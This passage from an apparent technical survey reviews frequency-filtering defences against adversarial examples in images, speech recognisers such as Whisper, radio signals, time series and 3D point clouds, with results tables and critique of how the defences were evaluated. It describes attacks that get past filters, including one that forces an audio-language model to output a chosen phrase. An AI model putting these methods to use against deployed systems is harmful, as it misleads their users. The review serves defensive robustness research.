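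Such gradients are hard to compute because the purifier calls a large network many times, and an exact calculation has to keep the intermediate results of every call. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, note that this often takes an impractical amount of memory. The DiffPure work had avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate states instead of storing them. Lee and Kim questioned whether that was the best way to attack a purifier and re-evaluated the existing defences. Pei and colleagues followed their protocol, which computes gradients through a simpler substitute for the denoising process.

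Diffusion purification had kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the adjoint attack at 8/255, but the stronger attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced this to 46.9%. *ADBM* (2024) describes a more direct test that uses the full gradient, averaged over many random draws, and saves memory by recomputing intermediate results when needed. In the same paper, DDIM, a common sampling method, could use fewer denoising steps without losing much robustness. Fewer steps reduce the computation needed for the exact gradient, so a developer can test such a purifier more thoroughly.

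Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients are still hard to compute quickly for their method and earlier ones, and that this makes the defences hard to evaluate. If one purifier beats another by a few points, the difference may therefore reflect how hard each is to attack with the available methods.

### Filtering inside adversarial training

A filter can also be part of a network trained to resist attacks. Bu and colleagues built a module that reweights the low and high frequencies of the feature maps during adversarial training. They found that convolutional layers build up high-frequency content as a network gets deeper, with a peak at the end of each stage (a group of layers with the same resolution), so they placed one module after each stage. In a WideResNet-34-10, the learned weight $\alpha$ on low frequencies averaged 0.69 in the first stage and 0.77 in the third.

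They added the module to ordinary adversarial training with PGD and to two refinements of it. TRADES uses a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent, was:

| Network | Training | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.6 | 49.9 |
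| ResNet-18 | AWP | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 53.9 | 55.2 |

The gains range from 0.4 to 1.8 points. In the ResNet-18, the module also lowered clean accuracy by more than two points with PGD and TRADES training. It helped the ResNet-18 more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.4% to 25.2% with PGD training.

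Not all of this improvement comes from filtering. Bu and colleagues also fixed $\alpha$ at several values in a ResNet-18. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the module gives

$$0.5\,\hat{x} + 0.5\,(x - \hat{x}) = 0.5\,x,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the low-pass part of the feature map $x$. It halves every value and filters nothing, so this setting serves as a control. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 53.9% for this control, 54.2% with low frequencies only ($\alpha = 1$) and 54.8% with learned weights. Favouring low frequencies therefore added 0.3 to 0.8 points. The learned result matches the one for TRADES training, where the network without the module scored 52.5%. If the runs are the same, more than half of the module's apparent gain was already present in the version with no filtering.

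The cut-off also seems to matter more under PGD than under AutoAttack, where it changed accuracy by about one point. Under PGD, accuracy was 52.3% with a cut-off of half the spectrum's length, 55.1% with a quarter and 55.3% with an eighth.

Other improvements to adversarial training have had a much larger effect than low-pass filtering. Using the bigger WideResNet-70-16, Bu and colleagues reached 57.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as an existing method without the filter. Huang, Wu and colleagues list a 2023 network trained partly on images from a diffusion model, which kept 70.5% accuracy under attack in their CIFAR-10 test and had 92.7% clean accuracy.

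## Audio, radio, time series and 3D point clouds

Anatomy largely determines the useful frequency band in speech, and transmitter design largely determines it in radio. A defender could therefore set the filter's cut-off without any attack data and perhaps lose very little accuracy on clean inputs. With photographs, it is hard to say in advance which frequencies a classifier needs.

### The speech band

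Speech recognisers usually work with 16,000 samples a second, so their inputs reach 8,000 Hz. The human voice lies mostly between about 300 and 5,000 Hz. Many recognisers also devote little of their input to the top of the band. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, first converts sound into a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands follow the way people hear pitch. A common formula for the mel scale is

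$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

The upper half of the spectrum, from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, takes up only 24% of this scale, and the top 1,000 Hz takes up 5%.

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, measured how removing the lowest and highest frequencies affects speech recognition. They trained Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, from scratch with many different band-pass filters. On 333 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the word error rate (substituted, missing and added words divided by words actually spoken) was 5.90% with the full band and 5.55% with only 200 to 7,000 Hz. The 5.55% came from the best of many filters, so the improvement may be luck, but removing the top eighth of the band evidently did no harm.

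They then attacked some of these models with the filter included in the gradient calculation. An attack succeeded if the model produced exactly the sentence that the attacker had chosen. The last column compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation, averaged over successful attacks:

| Band kept | Clean word error rate | Successful attacks | Speech-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
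| 300–7,000 Hz | 5.90% | 18 of 20 | 7.8 dB |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 5.94% | 18 of 20 | 7.6 dB |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 6.40% | 11 of 20 | 7.3 dB |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 7.09% | 12 of 20 | 7.4 dB |

Going from the first row to the third removes 60% of the band. If the model's sensitivity were spread evenly across the band, the linear model would predict a perturbation 1.6 times as large, or a 4 dB drop in the ratio. The measured drop was about 0.5 dB, but fewer attacks succeeded and the average excludes those that failed. Retraining presumably made each model more sensitive to the remaining frequencies, as it did for image classifiers.

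### Ready-made attacks on Whisper

Low-pass filters do well against most attacks that ignore them. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, computed six attacks on an unfiltered Whisper-small and then added a filter. The word error rates on English audiobook recordings, in per cent, were:

| Attack | No filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 16.3 |
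| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 77.7 | 39.2 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 78.8 | 42.0 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.5 | 14.9 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5 | 7.5 |
| Feature attack | 75.4 | 68.4 |

*Muting Whisper* describes a short sound that, when played before speech, makes Whisper end its transcript immediately. The same sound works on many recordings, but its effect depends closely on the model. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) trained one sound for each of two small versions of Whisper, and neither sound ever muted the version it was not trained on.

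Wong and Shen also tested a fifth-order Butterworth filter on the smaller version, Whisper-tiny. The sound muted every transcript without the filter and 99.5% with a cut-off of 7,500 Hz. The share fell to 35% at 7,000 Hz but rose to 55% at 5,000 Hz. Word error rates on clean audio hardly changed at any cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more of the attack, so the rise at 5,000 Hz is puzzling. Some of the removed frequencies may have been counteracting others, or the pattern may be peculiar to this one sound, since they ran most of their experiments only once.

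Liao and colleagues designed the feature attack themselves. It alters the features that another speech network, WavLM, extracts from a recording, and then turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech. A penalty discourages extra energy above 6,000 Hz. The attack never uses the filter, but its changes are mostly speech-like and the filter lets them through. Human listeners transcribed the attacked recordings with a word error rate of only 5.5%.

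The attack does not limit how far each audio sample may move, so it does not show that the filter fails when that movement is limited. It resembles the colour attack on CLIP, which also changed content that a low-pass filter has to preserve. On Mandarin speech, the feature attack's character error rate was almost the same with the filter (72.1%) as without it (72.3%). The other Mandarin results are less dependable, because the error rate with the filter was 10.0% on clean speech but 6.7% under the muting attack, and an attack should not make a transcript more accurate.

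Some perturbations are meant to hide who is speaking rather than change the words. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested defences that had no knowledge of the attack. The defences made the speaker's attributes easier to recover, but all of them increased the word error rate for one of the two attacks. A denoising network trained on ordinary background noise did not remove the perturbations at all.

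### Detectors that know speech

The detector in *WaveGuard* (2021) transcribes each recording before and after a transformation and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much. One transformation is a filter that weakens frequencies well above and well below the recording's average frequency. Another reduces the sampling rate to 6,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 3,000 Hz, then restores the original rate.

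Two more transformations rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. The mel transformation keeps the energy in 80 mel bands, discards the phases and estimates a new waveform. Linear predictive coding (LPC) keeps the parameters of a simple model of the vocal tract.

The experimenters tested the detector on DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, with 100 recordings. They first used a standard attack and then one that had to produce the same false transcript both before and after the transformation. The table gives the average peak perturbation at which the aware attack reduced detection to chance, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767:

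| Transformation | Detection accuracy, unaware attack | Peak perturbation, aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 81 |
| Filter | 99.5% | 92 |
| Coarser sample values | 98.5% | 215 |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 342 |
| LPC | 100% | 2,167 |
| Mel bands | 100% | 2,461 |

The filter appears almost perfect against attackers who don't know about it, but an attacker who does needs a perturbation only 14% larger than with no detector. Reducing the sampling rate requires a perturbation about four times as large, whereas the linear model predicts a factor of 1.6 if DeepSpeech is equally sensitive to all frequencies. The difference may arise because DeepSpeech relies more on the upper frequencies, or because the attack was harder to optimise, since the transcripts must match over a whole sentence.

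Against the mel and LPC versions of the detector, the attacker needed perturbations about 30 and 27 times as large as without a detector, and these were clearly audible. The researchers concluded that not all lessons from image defences carry over to speech. But the size of the perturbation needed depends on the gradients the attacker uses. Attacks that replaced the gradient of LPC with the identity never broke the detector, even with very large perturbations, while attacks that used a differentiable version of LPC did. Better gradients might reduce the required perturbation further.

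### Codecs and the quality of the gradient

Gradient quality turned out to matter a great deal for neural codecs, which compress sound with trained networks. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared three of them with MP3 and Opus, two conventional formats. They first used PGD without the codec, with a limit of 0.001 on a scale where the loudest sample is 1. Word error rates, in per cent, were:

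| Defence | Whisper-base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean speech | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| None, attacked | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 5.2 |

At very low bitrates, MP3 and Opus compression halved Whisper's errors but increased those of wav2vec 2.0, another speech recogniser. The compression evidently harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did.

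A neural codec replaces a stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then encodes what is left over with a second codebook, and so on. Choosing the nearest entry has zero gradient almost everywhere, like rounding in JPEG. Prescott and colleagues first attacked the codecs with the identity approximation. This aware attack worked poorly. With a budget of 0.005, it caused a word error rate of only 7.1% in Whisper defended by EnCodec, while the unaware attack had caused 10.5% with a fifth of that budget.

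Their better attack replaces the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries $e_j$, where $r$ is the vector that the codec has to encode:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r - e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-\|r - e_i\|^2/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ falls during the attack, so the average gradually approaches the codec's real choice. The final test uses the real codec. This attack caused substantially more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had often looked best in the unaware test because it removed much of the perturbation while preserving the speech, but most of that advantage disappeared under this attack.

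The same caution applies to audio-language models, which answer spoken requests directly. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the codec EnCodec stopped almost every attack meant to make a model produce the phrase "Hey Qwen". Noise reduction stopped all the attacks that reached the model through a loudspeaker and microphone, but 70% of those fed in directly still succeeded. An attack optimised through EnCodec might do considerably better against it.

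### Removing sounds people cannot hear

The main defence of Eisenhofer and colleagues removes more than the edges of the band. A loud tone can make quieter sounds nearby in frequency or time inaudible, and an attacker can hide a perturbation there. Their system, Dompteur, estimates the hearing threshold for each short time window and frequency, and deletes anything below it. A margin $\Phi$ raises the threshold to delete more. They trained Kaldi behind this filter, together with the 200–7,000 Hz band-pass, and attacked it with both filters in the calculation:

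| Margin | Successful attacks | Speech-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

A negative ratio means that the perturbation has more energy than the speech. The clean word error rate was 6.10% with no margin and 7.83% at 14 dB, so the defence reduces accuracy on clean speech only modestly. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could clearly hear the perturbations in attacks on Dompteur.

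The paper's main figure, 24.33 dB more perturbation, comes from the only two attacks that succeeded at a margin of 12 dB. At 6 dB, where most attacks succeeded, the increase over the undefended system was 10.5 dB, or about 3.4 times the amplitude. This is still far more than the band-pass filter achieved.

The attack may have been too weak at large margins. It sets the gradient to zero for every component below the threshold, so the gradient never favours raising a component above the threshold, even when that would help. Larger steps can cross the threshold by accident, and at 6 dB they increased the number of successes from 10 to 43. A smooth approximation of the threshold, like the one for codecs, would be a stronger test.

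### Radio signals

A modulation classifier identifies how a radio transmitter encodes information in a wave. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues studied 11 modulation schemes in windows of 128 complex samples, with frequency indices up to 64. On average, the clean signals had most of their energy below index 15, while FGSM and PGD perturbations were spread over a much wider range of frequencies.

They passed signals and perturbations separately through a second-order Butterworth filter and compared their power before and after. With a cut-off below 15, the filter removed a larger share of the perturbation than of the signal. Above 15, it removed similar shares of both. They still chose a cut-off of 20 because it gave the highest accuracy under attack.

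The gain varied between schemes. The last column is the improvement in the signal-to-perturbation ratio:

| Scheme | Change in signal power | Change in perturbation power | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −1.75 dB | −3.83 dB | 2.1 dB |
| GFSK | −0.29 dB | −2.13 dB | 1.8 dB |
| QAM16 | −1.62 dB | −2.52 dB | 0.9 dB |
| PAM4 | −1.65 dB | −1.77 dB | 0.1 dB |
| AM-SSB | −9.79 dB | −2.99 dB | −6.8 dB |
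| Average of all 11 | −1.94 dB | −2.47 dB | 0.5 dB |

AM-SSB is a form of voice transmission that uses only the frequencies on one side of the carrier. The filter removed about 90% of its power, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suspect that their symmetric filter does not suit it. Without AM-SSB, the average gain is 1.3 dB, still small compared with the 8 dB in the worked example for photographs. If the table uses the cut-off of 20, a perturbation with a flat spectrum would have lost about 4.6 dB, so the measured loss of 2.5 dB suggests that these perturbations had a good deal of energy at low frequencies.

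Training and testing on filtered signals raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD by about 20% on average, much more than one would expect from these ratios. As in the Alibaba contest, retraining may explain much of this gain. The attacks apparently did not account for the filter.

### Certified filtering

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also combined the filter with a certified defence, which guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given input. Their method, Filtered Randomized Smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the signal and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading answer has probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, the vote is safe against any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

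$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice the probabilities are estimates from 10,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers filter-aware attacks too, because it applies to every perturbation of that size.

The filter can be applied before or after the noise is added. If it is applied after, it counts as part of the classifier and the formula does not change. With a cut-off of 20, it also removes about two thirds of the added noise, which should make the votes more consistent and so raise $p_A$. If the filter is applied first, the guarantee becomes $R$ divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two signals. This constant is at most 1 for a low-pass filter that amplifies nothing,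 so the guarantee is no weaker.

In the experiments, adding noise and then filtering gave better certified accuracy than adversarial training. It is unclear whether the filter improved on ordinary randomized smoothing, because the paper's results section ranks ordinary smoothing consistently ahead of the other models, while its conclusion ranks the filtered version first.

The size of the guarantee is also uncertain, because the paper sets $\sigma$ to 0.001 but calls this a variance. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, $R$ cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, the largest possible radius is 0.0032, smaller than the weakest attack in the filter tests (0.005). If it is the variance, the limit is about 0.10.

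### An attack shaped like the signal

An attacker can get past a filter without knowing its cut-off by copying the spectrum of ordinary data. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, built a universal perturbation that can play on a loop in the background. Their training adds a penalty whenever a Fourier coefficient of the attacked signal exceeds twice the clean one:

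$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; |\hat{x}_k + \hat{v}_k| - 2|\hat{x}_k|\big),$$

where $x$ is the signal and $v$ the perturbation. A later stage of training compares the coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so that the penalty also works where the signal is weak. At each step, the training shifts the perturbation by a random time $t$, which multiplies coefficient $k$ by $e^{2\pi i k t/T}$ for a loop of length $T$. The attack then works wherever in the loop the recording begins.

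The first test used Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of single words. For each cut-off, Coda and colleagues trained a new classifier on filtered clean recordings. They set the strength of each attack so that it succeeded about 40% of the time at 8,000 Hz, where the filter removes nothing. At cut-offs of 500 Hz and below, every attack except the Fourier attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. The Fourier attack's success rate never fell below 32%.

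Even against the other attacks, the result is poor for filtering, because a 500 Hz cut-off removes most of the voice band. That loss would be unacceptable for many uses of speech recognition.

The second dataset contained electrical emissions from 20 household devices, such as a desktop monitor and a table fan, and the task was to identify the device. The Fourier attack averaged a success rate of about 82% across all cut-offs, while the success rates of FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 70% to below 40%.

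Restricting the spectrum of a perturbation makes an attack less effective, as the linear model predicts. At the same strength, FGSM did better than the Fourier attack on unfiltered classifiers, particularly when the perturbation was weak, although FGSM has the advantage of computing a new perturbation for each input. In many of the speech tests, the Fourier perturbation had a tenth of the signal's power, which a listener would hear as background noise.

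Detectors like WaveGuard had trouble with the Fourier attack even though it was not optimised against them. Coda and colleagues transformed attacked and clean recordings and measured how often the classifier's output changed more for the attacked one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With MP3 compression, the figure was 60% for the Fourier attack and 92% for the ordinary universal perturbation. With a reduced sampling rate, the figures were 52% and 89%.

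The attack did not transfer convincingly to a full speech recogniser. On DeepSpeech, with a perturbation about a third as powerful as the speech, it succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Gaussian noise of the same power.

### Frequencies on a 3D shape

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points in space, often from a laser scanner. The points do not lie on a regular grid, so the usual Fourier transform does not apply directly. *LPF-Defense* (Naderi, Etemadi and colleagues, 2022) instead used spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere.

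They place the object's centre at the origin and record the distance $f(\theta,\phi)$ from the centre to the object in each direction. They then express this function as a weighted sum of harmonics,

$$f = \sum_{l \ge 0}\, \sum_{|m| \le l} a_{lm} Y_{lm},$$

where $a_{lm}$ is the coefficient of the harmonic $Y_{lm}$. The degree $l$ plays the role of frequency. Degree 0 is a perfect sphere, low degrees give the broad shape, and high degrees give corners and other fine detail. The filter multiplies each coefficient by a Gaussian weight that shrinks as $l$ grows, and then moves the points to their new distances. A sharp cut-off left ripples on flat surfaces, much like ringing in a photograph.

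This description suits a ball better than a chair, because a line from the centre of a chair may cross its surface several times, but $f$ has only one value in each direction. Where neighbouring directions meet different parts of the chair, $f$ changes abruptly, and the filter may smooth away a real part of the object.

Naderi and colleagues found that attacks mostly changed the coefficients at middle and high degrees, above about 20. They divided each change by the size of the clean coefficient, which is small at high degrees for a smooth object. A perturbation with equal energy in every coefficient would therefore also look high-frequency, as in the wavelet measurements on photographs.

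They trained one classifier on filtered shapes alone and another on filtered and original shapes together. At test time, they filtered the attacked shapes. For attacks that moved or added points, they first removed outliers, points unusually far from their neighbours. With PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, accuracy in per cent was:

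| Defence | Clean | Moved points | Added points | 200 points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Outlier removal only | 87.8 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 43.1 |
| Trained on filtered shapes | 84.9 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 61.2 |
| Trained on both | 91.8 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

Outlier removal alone provides most of the recovery from attacks that move or add points, and the filter and retraining add only about four percentage points. They help much more when the attack deletes 200 of the 1,024 points. Such an attack adds nothing for a filter to remove, but it often deletes corners and edges, which a classifier trained on rounded shapes has presumably learned to do without.

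Training on both filtered and unfiltered shapes also raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Training on filtered shapes alone was less reliable. With PointNet++, a later version of the network, it lowered clean accuracy from 89.6% to 76.2%, while accuracy against attacks that moved points was 83.3%. Clean accuracy was probably lower than attacked accuracy because the clean test used unfiltered shapes, which this classifier was not trained on, whereas the attacked shapes were filtered first.

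The attacks targeted the original classifiers, without the filter or retraining. An attacker who knows about the filter could stretch or bend the object smoothly, which changes mainly the low degrees that the filter keeps. Finding such a change takes more work than for a photograph because matching points to directions is not differentiable, but BPDA can be used to approximate the gradient. How large the deformation would have to be, and whether people would notice it, has not been measured.

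### The gap under a filter-aware attack

Speech has the clearest range of frequencies that a low-pass filter can safely remove, since a recogniser works as well without anything above 7,000 Hz and almost as well without anything above 5,000 Hz. But an attacker who knows about the filter can keep the perturbation inside the voice band with almost no change in its size. Removing inaudible sound or rebuilding speech from a compact description makes attacks much harder than low-pass filtering does, though better gradients may reduce that advantage.

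For radio, the gap depends on the modulation scheme and is often narrow. For device emissions, the Fourier attack closed the gap without using the filter. For 3D shapes, the published results show a gap only for attacks on the undefended classifier. Knowing the useful band from physics makes filtering easier for the defender, but the attacker can look up the same band.
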